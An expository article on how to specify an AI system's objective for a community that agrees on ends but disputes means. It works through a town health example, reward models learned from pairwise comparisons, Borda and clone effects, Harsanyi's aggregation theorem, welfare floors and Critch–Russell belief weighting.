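# Specifying the objective of an AI system for a community that agrees on ends and disagrees on means

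## Shared ends, disputed means: what has to be specified

The objective of an AI system is what its developers build or instruct it to pursue. They may write it as a formula, a set of weights or a text, or they may train the system on a reward. A system that works for one person can take its objective from that person, but one that works for a community, such as a town's health service or the volunteers who write an encyclopedia, serves many people who seldom agree on everything. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates the problem of direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, from that of social alignment, in which it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects.

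Members of a community often want the same result but disagree about how to get it, which looks like an easy kind of disagreement to settle. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that where people agree on ends, the only remaining questions are technical ones about means, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". The economist Milton Friedman (1966), in his essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, thought most disputes over economic policy were of this sort. His main example was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both want people to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising low wages, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty because the people who lose work will outweigh those who gain. Friedman conceded that people who agreed on the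 economic effects might still differ over political or social ones, and he described his view of the source of these disputes as an empirical claim that could be refuted.

If Berlin and Friedman are right, a community only has to give the AI system its shared goal, and the system can use evidence to choose the means. Whether that is enough depends on what the members agree on.

### Terms and a formula

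An *end* is an outcome that members want for its own sake, such as fewer deaths. A *means* is a method or policy that people choose because they expect it to bring about an end, though some may also value or reject it in itself. A *preference* ranks one option above another. A *utility function* expresses such a ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority voting or adding up utilities, combines many people's preferences or judgments into one collective ranking or choice.

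How much a member i values a method a then depends on two things, what the member expects the method to do and how much the member cares about the results:

V_i(a) = Σ_o p_i(o|a) u_i(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, p_i(o|a) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o if the community adopts method a, and u_i(o) is the value that i places on that outcome. The member weights the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same expression for a person's view of an AI system's action. It uses the expected *change* in each outcome's probability instead of the probability itself, which does not change the ranking of methods.

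Members share their ends when all the u_i are the same. Any difference between their valuations must then come from their predictions, the p_i.

### A town and two methods

A town of 100 residents wants its health system to prevent deaths, and every resident values each prevented death equally. The system can adopt method A or method B. Sixty residents believe one model of how the methods work, M1, and forty believe another, M2.

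| Residents | Model | Deaths averted by A | Deaths averted by B | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | M1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 40 | M2 | 0 | 9 | B |

The figures may be certain or averages over many possible outcomes. Since each death counts the same, only the average enters the formula, so V_i is the number of deaths that a resident expects a method to avert. The sixty value A at 10 and B at 8; the forty value A at 0 and B at 9. Everyone has the same u, but the town still splits sixty to forty.

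### Three disputes that look alike

As described, the town's dispute is over predictions. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson called this disagreement in belief, and contrasted it with disagreement in attitude, where people favour different things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two researchers both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a proposed treatment would do it. If the town ran a trial of both methods and the results convinced everyone of M1, all hundred residents would value A at 10 and B at 8, and the forty would change sides. If the trial supported M2 instead, the sixty would change sides. The dispute is purely factual in the sense that it can end without anyone changing what they want.

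AI research offers a current example. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that almost no one wants AI systems to take over, so researchers who put other aims ahead of preventing a takeover must think one is implausible. The paper acknowledges that values can influence even this dispute, for instance through disagreements about how to study the effects of AI systems.

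A purely factual dispute can still be hard to settle. The town may have to choose before any trial produces results, or no trial may be possible, and then the decision has to rely on somebody's probability estimates. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that even if people could state their intentions precisely, a system that acts on consequences would still need an accurate model of the world. Berlin's experts or machines can settle a question of means only when there is enough evidence to settle it.

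The same vote can come from a dispute over *the method itself*. Suppose all hundred residents accept M1, so that nobody doubts that A averts ten deaths and B eight. Method A, however, works through compulsory home inspections, and forty residents resent these as much as they would regret three deaths. The formula needs another term:

V_i(a) = Σ_o p_i(o|a) u_i(o) − c_i(a)

For the forty, c_i(A) is 3, so they value A at 7 and B at 8. The town again splits sixty to forty, but this time a trial would not change the split, because the residents already agree on what it would show. We could just as well list the inspections among the outcomes. The u_i would then differ between residents, making it clear that they share one end but not all of them.

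Unequal burdens count in the sum in the same way. If A closed the clinic in the district where the forty live, their longer journeys would replace the inspections in the sum. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) discuss COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, which promised a large benefit to public health but threatened privacy and could burden some groups more than others. How many infections an app prevents and how much data it collects are questions of fact, but how much the privacy is worth is not. They conclude that the verdict depends on which liberties people value most and which they are willing to give up.

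Some residents might refuse inspections however many lives they saved. No finite c_i describes such a person, since enough lives would always outweigh it. Korinek and Balwit mention such rankings, in which one consideration always takes priority over another, as an example of preferences that no utility function can capture. A designer who asks only about outcomes will miss these people. Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public which outcomes they wanted and, separately, which values should constrain how a system achieves them.

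Residents may also disagree about *what the end is*. Suppose again that everyone accepts M1 and that nobody minds either method. The ten people A would save have an average of two more years to live, while the eight B would save have an average of thirty. Sixty residents count deaths, so they prefer A. The other forty count the years of life each person would lose, so they value A at 20 years of life and B at 240. Every resident would sign a statement that the health system should avert deaths, yet the town again splits sixty to forty. A trial can measure deaths and years of life, but it cannot determine which the residents ought to count.

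Friedman's own example has this weakness. He called "living wage" ambiguous, and two people who agree exactly on what a law would do to wages may still disagree about whether the resulting wage is enough to live on. Similarly, Stevenson's researchers would both say they want to cure disease, and may agree on which treatment would cure which disease, but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

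Full information would settle a dispute over predictions but not the other two. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things with which developers might align an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Informed preferences are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. If the residents differ only in their predictions, their informed preferences coincide, and all hundred want whichever method averts more deaths. If forty of them resent inspections, or count years of life, full information would not remove the disagreement. Gabriel cites David Hume for the claim that complete information and sound reasoning are compatible with any end. Stevenson similarly wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that people who agree on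 all the facts but have different aims still have an ethical issue to resolve.

Real disputes usually mix different kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's example of a wage negotiation, the union wants higher pay and the company does not, and they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company earns. Friedman warned that laymen and experts alike are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit what they already want. A resident who hates home inspections may come to believe that they do not work, and will then give that prediction as the reason for opposing them when the real objection is to the method itself. So even if a survey finds that a community is divided over facts, settling those facts may not end the dispute.

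### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The difficulty matters in practice because developers of language models take part of the objective from human comparisons, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and people mark which answer they prefer. The developers then train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that gives each answer a single score r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers adjust the reward model to reduce the average loss across pairs. The loss for each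 pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin and large when it trails. They then train the language model itself to write answers that score well. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks where a program can check the result.

Adding five points to every answer's score changes no predicted choice, so the comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the procedure as fitting a hidden utility function to pairwise choices.

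If the town's residents compared A with B, their choices would carry information about V_i(A) − V_i(B), which mixes their predictions with their values. Konya and colleagues call this normative-empirical conflation. Every version of the town in which the residents split would yield the same data, sixty choices for A and forty for B. A reward model trained on these choices could not distinguish a resident who thinks A is useless from one who thinks A works but resents it, or from one who counts years of life.

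Raters of language models also face contested terms. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives three conditions under which it is reasonable to treat disagreement between raters as random error that averaging will remove: the raters must understand the question in the same way, they must have stable views, and the interface must record those views without distortion. "Helpfulness" fails the first condition because it involves trade-offs that people weigh according to their own values, so an average of helpfulness ratings does not measure a single thing.

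### Three candidate objectives

A developer who builds the town's system must therefore specify more than "avert deaths". The system needs a way to count deaths, a set of probabilities, a way to account for people who object to a method in itself, and a rule for when residents disagree. The literature offers three broad candidates for that rule.

*Summed preferences.* The system chooses the method with the largest total Σ_i V_i(a), where each resident's V_i uses that resident's own predictions and values. This is the preference-satisfaction view, which aims to satisfy members' preferences as much as possible in total. It has a formal precedent in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the theorem for people who share the same beliefs. If an agent acts for them in such a way that no one could do better without someone else doing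 worse, its policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The paper then studies people whose beliefs differ, as the residents' beliefs do in the town.

*The shared goal under pooled or expert beliefs.* The system takes the common u from the residents, uses a single set of probabilities p*, and chooses the method with the largest Σ_o p*(o|a) u(o). The probabilities may come from experts or from belief pooling, which combines several people's probabilities, for example by a weighted average. Konya and colleagues propose an objective of this form, in which the public states what it wants and the predictions come from the best available model of the world.

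*A public-interest criterion.* The system judges a decision by what the residents share or can justify to one another, rather than by adding up their preferences. The best-known ancestor of this idea is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue for aligning each AI system with norms that people agree it should follow. Bondi and colleagues reject judging a project only by its total net benefit, without regard to who receives it. They would ask whether the project gives every member of the affected community more real freedom to live in ways they have reason to value, and would have the community decide which freedoms those are.

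## Adding up preferences about methods

The main formal argument for summing members' preferences is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person in a group, and a planner acting for them, ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery is an option that leads to each outcome with a known probability. The theorem also assumes Pareto indifference, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, plus perhaps a constant.

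Two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities leave everyone indifferent, so the planner's valuation can depend only on the list of those expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries puts each person's expected utility halfway between its two values, and it must do the same to the planner's. The corresponding rule holds for every other mixture, so the planner's valuation is a linear function of the list. The theorem does not determine the weights, and Harsanyi needed stronger conditions to guarantee that they are positive. It also gives no way to compare a unit of one person's utility with a unit of another's.

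Some writers on AI treat the theorem as close to decisive. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It argues that such a system has to add up people's utilities, because under any other rule it could make a choice that is bad for all of them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem as their reason for considering only weighted sums in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

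### The assumption of common beliefs

The lotteries in Harsanyi's model have known probabilities, so everyone agrees on how likely each option is to produce each outcome and can differ only in what they want. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object that in many real disagreements people all want the same things, such as peace and prosperity, but have very different views about how to get them.

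Their example of what goes wrong is a duel between two gentlemen. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A gentleman who expects to win with probability p values the duel at p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above five sixths. If each is 85% sure of winning, both prefer to fight, and the sum of their expected utilities is positive. But one will win and the other will die, so their actual utilities will add up to −4. Gilboa and colleagues call this agreement *spurious unanimity*, a term they take from the economist Philippe Mongin. They claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that the duel must be stopped.

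Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people hold different beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) likewise summarises the later literature as showing that a utilitarian sum can respect every unanimous preference only if all individuals share one probability distribution. Critch and Russell correct the theorem for people who keep their different beliefs by letting the weights shift over time towards those whose predictions come true.

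The duellists want opposite outcomes, whereas the residents of the town in the previous section all want to prevent deaths. When everyone has the same u, the sum of their valuations simplifies:

Σ_i V_i(a) = Σ_i Σ_o p_i(o|a) u(o) = n Σ_o p̄(o|a) u(o)

Here n is the number of residents and p̄ is the plain average of their probabilities. Summing preferences therefore means pursuing the shared goal with averaged beliefs. In the town, sixty residents believe the model M1 and forty believe M2, so A's total is 60 × 10 + 40 × 0 = 600 expected deaths averted and B's is 60 × 8 + 40 × 9 = 840. B has the higher total, although A would win a majority vote by sixty to forty.

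In this town the sum looks like the better guide. Choosing B leads to two more deaths than choosing A if M1 is right, but nine fewer if M2 is right. A is therefore the better choice only if M1 has a probability above 9/11, or about 82%, and a sixty-forty vote is weak evidence for that. However, the sum gives M1 a weight of 60% only because sixty people believe it, so the totals would still be 600 and 840 if those sixty had read every relevant trial and the other forty had read none.

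### What a reward model does with the same disagreement

A developer who trains a reward model on the residents' choices never sees these totals. Suppose each resident always picks the method they expect to avert more deaths. The data then contain sixty choices of A for every forty of B, and the reward model gives A the higher score. The data don't show that the forty expect A to avert nine fewer deaths than B, while the sixty expect it to avert only two more.

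Noise in the residents' choices preserves some of this information, because under the Bradley–Terry model people choose more consistently when they see a larger gap. If a difference of ten deaths counts as one point of reward, each of the sixty picks A about 55% of the time and each of the forty about 29% of the time, so B wins more than half of all comparisons. If a single death counts as one point, each of the sixty picks A 88% of the time and each of the forty almost never does, so A wins 53% of comparisons. Which method scores higher therefore depends on how erratically the residents choose, which is unrelated to how many lives either method would save.

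More data of the same kind would not help. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that populations with different total welfare can produce the same win rates, unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage. In the town, if the forty expected B to avert one death instead of nine, their noiseless choices would not change, but the totals would become 600 for A and 520 for B.

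The possible loss is larger when people choose more decisively. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and co-authors for utilities scaled between 0 and 1, with a parameter η for how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. In the worst case, the total welfare of the best answer exceeds that of the answer the reward model scores highest by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η. Any rule that gets one anonymous comparison from each person has a worst case that is as bad to within a factor of about two. A second comparison from each person would help a good deal, because under some structural conditions two are enough to work out what types of people the population contains and in what proportions.

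### Borda scores and near-duplicates

With more than two options, a reward model behaves like a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. The *Borda score* of an answer is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that the developer can adjust freely.

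To see why it holds, take one answer y and compare it with a random rival z. When training has reduced the average loss as far as possible, a small change in y's score r(y) no longer affects the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y ≻ z)]

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. On the left is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and on the right is the win rate that y actually has, its Borda score. The predicted win rate goes up whenever r(y) does, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

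Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. It tends to rank answers highly when few people object to them, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger for minorities with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer other material to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is a small improvement for most users and a serious loss for those who need the grant to afford college.

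A Borda score also depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the town's developer adds B′, a version of B with slightly shorter clinic hours, and all hundred residents expect it to avert half a death fewer than B. If the residents choose without noise, the win rates are as follows.

| Method | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
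| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding a slightly worse copy of A would have helped A in the same way. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects first reduce each pair to a single majority label. With that step, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders options by how many majority contests they win, and A comes first again. The method the town adopts therefore depends on a technical step in preparing the data.

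Near-duplicates are common in language-model data because a model asked for several answers often gives the same answer in different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method is not robust to near-duplicates and propose a weighted version. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so paraphrases split one region's weight. In a small test with one prompt and language models as annotators, added duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. The weighted version's guarantee requires people's choice probabilities to change smoothly as answers become more alike, so it does not cover residents who always pick B over B′. It also depends on the similarity measure the developer chooses.

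Real reward models are further from the ideal case because they use one set of parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-authors about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first, which no standard voting rule would do. This can happen because training fits all the comparisons at once, and those with more influence on the parameters can outweigh the unanimous one.

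### When disagreement is only noise

These results count against pooling comparisons to balance different interests, but reward learning can also be justified as a method of estimation. If all annotators respond to the same underlying quality and differ only through random errors, combining their labels is statistically sound. Procaccia and colleagues note that when a single reward function generates all the choices, the standard fit converges to that function as the number of comparisons grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a person with one true utility and independent random errors as a special case of their model. Halpern and colleagues grant that methods based on this assumption have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

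A community that shares an end seems to meet one condition of this defence, since there is a fact about which method averts more deaths, and a resident who picks the other one is mistaken. The defence also requires residents to judge independently. If 101 residents did so, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The sixty residents who prefer A all rely on M1, so if M1 is wrong they are all wrong, and asking another thousand people who believe it would only make the reward model more confident. *Position* (2026), an argument for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, makes this point about feedback in general. People say they want factually correct answers, but they rate answers by what feels right given their prior beliefs, so a model trained on their ratings learns their misconceptions.

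The defence fails more completely when people want different things. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with only two annotators and two options, no algorithm can always recover the annotators' average reward, even from unlimited comparisons. Suppose one annotator favours the first option by 20 points and the other favours the second by 10. Each will almost always choose the option they favour, so each option will win about half the comparisons. The split would be practically the same if the second annotator's preference were 30 points, but the second option would then have the higher average reward.

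It therefore matters how much of the disagreement between annotators is noise, and recent work mostly puts the share lower than developers used to assume. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and plural values as other sources of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats differences in preference data as expressions of human values and recommends collecting ratings and demonstrations alongside pairwise choices, which lose detail even when the developer knows who made them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues, more pessimistically, that an annotator's response often represents no genuine preference. In such cases there is neither a common truth to estimate nor a private interest to add to the sum. That would also undermine attempts to fit a separate reward model to each annotator.

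### Impact, random labellers and welfare floors

If the developer does know what each person prefers, better options become available. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe every option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted total of those features, with a list of weights θ_n for person n. For a choice z between two options, α_z is the difference between their features. A model with weights θ takes the first option with probability σ(α_z·θ). Its *impact* is the vector

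ψ(θ) = E_z[α_z (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)]

averaged over the choices the model will face. The vector measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. Person n's welfare, again compared with a coin toss, is simply θ_n·ψ. Total welfare is θ̄·ψ, where θ̄ is the weighted average of everyone's θ_n.

Their main theorem is that the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each impact inside it corresponds to one setting of the model's weights, ignoring changes to the weights that don't affect any choice. Finding the model with the greatest total welfare then means maximising a linear function over the polytope, which economists and computer scientists know how to do.

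The town has only one choice to make, so its impact depends only on the probability q of picking A. Each of the sixty expects A to avert two more deaths than B and gains 2(q − ½), while each of the forty gains 9(½ − q). Always picking B gives the sixty −1 each and the forty +4.5 each, for the maximum total of +120.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled labels has the same impact as the much simpler procedure of drawing a labeller at random for each question and doing what that labeller would do. The proof uses the same kind of balance between predicted and actual choices as the Borda theorem, and it assumes that training and deployment contain the same mix of questions. In the town, with noiseless labels, a system that answers with the fitted probabilities picks A 60% of the time. Total welfare is −24, which is worse than tossing a coin. A system that always takes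 the highest-scoring option would pick A every time, for a total of −120.

When labels are noiseless and each labeller has the same influence on every question, the procedure is a *random dictatorship*. One advantage is that nobody can do better by misreporting what they want. This no longer holds when labels are noisy, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators in ordinary reward learning have an incentive to misreport.

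Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. They construct a population in which one person's strong wishes exactly cancel the weaker, opposite wishes of everyone else, so the sum contains only a faint preference that everybody shares. The best model would act on that preference, but each possible dictator acts on the wishes that matter more to them, and the shared preference is almost entirely lost. Their bound on the loss shrinks as people's preferences become more alike, and the extreme pattern did not appear in any of the four datasets they examined.

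A developer can also maximise total welfare subject to a *welfare floor*, a level b_n below which person n's welfare may not fall:

maximise θ̄·ψ subject to θ_n·ψ ≥ b_n for every n

The solution is an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight for exactly the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than under a coin toss. Other floors could limit each person's loss to some fraction of the most they could have gained, or raise the worst-off person as high as possible.

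In the town, a floor of zero forces the system to toss a coin, since any other choice puts one side below zero. If residents may lose up to half of what they could have gained, each of the sixty must get at least −0.5, and the best system picks B three times in four. The total falls from 120 to 60.

This floor makes little sense for a town with a purely factual dispute. The sixty have no separate interest to protect, since they and the forty want to avert the same deaths. Compared with always choosing B, picking A a quarter of the time averts an average of 0.5 more deaths if M1 is true and 2.25 fewer if M2 is true. Residents who turned out to be wrong would be unlikely to thank the designer for respecting their forecast. If the forty instead stood to lose their local clinic, a floor would protect something they would still care about after learning all the facts. Wojtowicz and colleagues'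 θ_n comes from a person's choices and does not distinguish these cases. Their results also depend on preferences being linear in the chosen features, and they leave open who should set the floors.

### Minorities under averaging

Averaging people's preference vectors also affects how often each group gets its way. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined a method that other researchers had proposed for the Moral Machine, a survey that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The method infers a vector of weights for each participant and averages the vectors. Feffer and colleagues considered a majority and a minority, where everyone in a group has the same vector of length one, and asked how often the minority would get its way in cases where the two groups disagree.

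The minority always wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more. In their set-up, a 40% minority whose vector is at right angles to the majority's wins about 37% of disputed cases. At an angle of 150 degrees, it wins about a quarter. A random dictatorship would give it 40% at any angle. The minority loses influence because the vectors are averaged before any decision is made, and only the direction of the average affects decisions. When the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's vector shortens the average instead of turning it.

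Strategic reporting makes the problem worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average exactly match its true preferences. The two groups' best replies do not always reach a stable pair of reports, but whenever they do, the majority wins every disputed case.

The forty residents who resent compulsory inspections can naturally demand to win a proportional share of cases. This demand would be odd from residents who only forecast different results, because they would rather lose every case if their forecast is wrong.

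### Separating support from prediction

Every procedure so far takes people's valuations of methods as its starting point. In an appendix, Konya and colleagues work out what this does to the sum. Using the change in each outcome's probability, Δp_i(o|a), the total is

Σ_i V_i(a) = Σ_i Σ_o u_i(o) Δp_i(o|a)

Each term multiplies u_i(o), which only the member can supply, by Δp_i(o|a), which the member may have wrong. In their example, Alice compares a chatbot's possible replies to a person in a health crisis. She wants the reply that gives the person the best chance of survival, but she has no medical training and may pick one that lowers it. Adding more people like Alice or combining the V_i differently would not remove the mistake, because each V_i already contains a prediction.

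Separating the two requires knowing how much people value each possible future. Since nobody can rate them all, Konya and colleagues approximate u_i with a list of objectives:

u_i(o) ≈ Σ_j s_i(j) m_j(o)

Here s_i(j) is member i's support for objective j, and m_j(o) is 1 if outcome o achieves the objective and 0 if it does not. Substituting this into V_i and changing the order of the sums gives V_i(a) ≈ Σ_j s_i(j) Δp_i(j|a), where Δp_i(j|a) is how much member i thinks the action changes the chance of achieving j. Support and prediction are now separate factors, so the designer can combine the first across members and replace the second:

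V(a) ≈ Σ_j S(j) Δp*(j|a)

S(j) is the community's combined support for the objective, for instance the sum of the s_i(j), and Δp* is the best available estimate of the action's effect. The town has one objective, which everyone supports. The system picks A if the best estimate agrees with M1 and B if it agrees with M2. The number of residents who believe each model no longer affects the choice.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give a general reason for such a separation. They see no reason for one theorem to answer both what a society should believe, which is a question about knowledge, and how it should weigh its members' welfare, which is a question of ethics. Members can also check a list of objectives more easily than a reward function, and can dispute an expert's forecast without reopening the question of what they want.

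Whether the remedy works depends first on the list of objectives. Konya and colleagues tried their method on three kinds of mental-health conversation and got 15 to 21 objectives for each. About a third were values such as compassion, which describe how a chatbot should behave, so they don't fit well into a formula about making outcomes more likely.

The formula also adds up objectives as though the value of each didn't depend on the others. The good outcomes included the user feeling validated and reassured, and the bad outcomes included the user coming away with a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health. Reassurance that rests on a false belief may have no value, or negative value, but the formula would still count it in full before subtracting for the error.

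Weighting the objectives is a further difficulty. Two people may both support reassurance and accuracy but disagree about which should give way, and a vote on each objective does not capture this. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that public support is an imperfect measure and suggest that one might also ask how much time people would give to an objective. When they scored their rules for the chatbot's behaviour, they took a plain average over all the objectives, which treats them as equally important. The formula also would not capture the dispute between residents who count deaths and those who count years of life.

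The other assumption is that a best estimate exists. Konya and colleagues had no model that could predict every reply's effects, so they asked mental-health experts whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, and assumed that the rules' effects are independent and add up. A rule's score was the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35, so on balance the experts expected every rule to do some good. A low score can reflect disagreement among the experts, but also a rule that is irrelevant to most objectives. The scores are far from a precise forecast of how a reply will affect a user.

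Even this may be too much to expect for larger decisions. Pivato and Tchouante observe that it is unclear how to assign precise probabilities in pandemics, climate change and macroeconomics, and that objective probabilities may not exist for a hypothetical war or financial crisis in 2060. In such cases, a designer who writes Δp* into the formula still has to decide whose probabilities to use.

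## Combining beliefs when the goal is shared

The simplest source of probabilities for the town's health system is the residents' own beliefs. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give each resident's beliefs, and whether to change the weights as evidence comes in. Critch and Russell worked out an answer for a more general case, where the people an AI system serves may differ in their goals as well as their beliefs.

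### A bet over a cake

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it.

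A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this policy. It sees the cake before it acts, and neither utility function depends on the cake's colour. With a weight of r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob, giving Alice everything scores 30r, halving the cake scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore halves the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person whatever the colour. At the two boundary values it could break ties by colour, but one of the owners would still expect no more than 20.

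Critch and Russell's mixture lemma describes the policies that do work. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, where each person judges by their own beliefs. According to the lemma, any such policy is also the best policy for a single imaginary problem that begins with the toss of a weighted coin. If the coin picks Alice, the world works as she believes and the payoff is her utility. If it picks Bob, the world works as he believes and the payoff is his. The robot never sees the coin, but what it observes is evidence about how the coin fell. After an observation E, it should choose the action a that maximises

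Σ_j w_j P_j(E) E_j[u_j | E, a]

Here w_j is person j's initial weight, P_j(E) is the probability j assigned to the observation, and E_j is an expectation under j's beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, and halving it scores 20.

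It is less clear that anyone should want a robot to settle bets like this. Halving the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. They would accept a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because each person would need a chance of winning above two thirds to prefer it to half the cake, and Alice and Bob cannot both have that chance. Critch and Russell also note that such agreements require the losers to keep to them after the bets are decided.

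### From bets to credences

The bet disappears if Alice and Bob want the same thing. When every u_j is the same function u, the robot maximises Σ_j w_j P_j(E) E_j[u | E, a]. Dividing by the total Σ_k w_k P_k(E), which is the same for every action, gives a weighted average of the members' forecasts, with new weights

w_j′ = w_j P_j(E) / Σ_k w_k P_k(E)

This is Bayes' rule for someone who learns E after starting with a credence of w_j in member j's model of the world. Critch (2017) wrote in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the shift in weights resembles Bayesian updating algebraically but means something quite different, since the weights there determine whose utility the machine favours. With a common end there are no separate interests to favour, so the weight on a person is a degree of confidence in that person's model.

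In the town, a headcount gives M1 a weight of 0.6 and M2 a weight of 0.4. Dividing the earlier totals of 600 and 840 by the hundred residents gives 6 expected deaths averted for A and 8.4 for B. Suppose a pilot study then produces a result that was five times as likely under M1 as under M2.

| | Weight on M1 | Weight on M2 | Deaths averted by A | Deaths averted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
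| After the pilot | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.8 | 8.1 |

The system switches to A, as it would for any result more than three times as likely under M1. A sum with fixed weights stays at 6 against 8.4 and still favors B, because residents who are certain of their models keep making the same forecasts whatever the pilot finds.

This only determines how the designer revises the weights. The theorem allows any starting weights, which two companies or two countries would presumably set by bargaining. Weight can also shift only among models that somebody in the town holds, so if M1 and M2 are both wrong, the evidence favours whichever is less wrong, and the system may become very confident in it.

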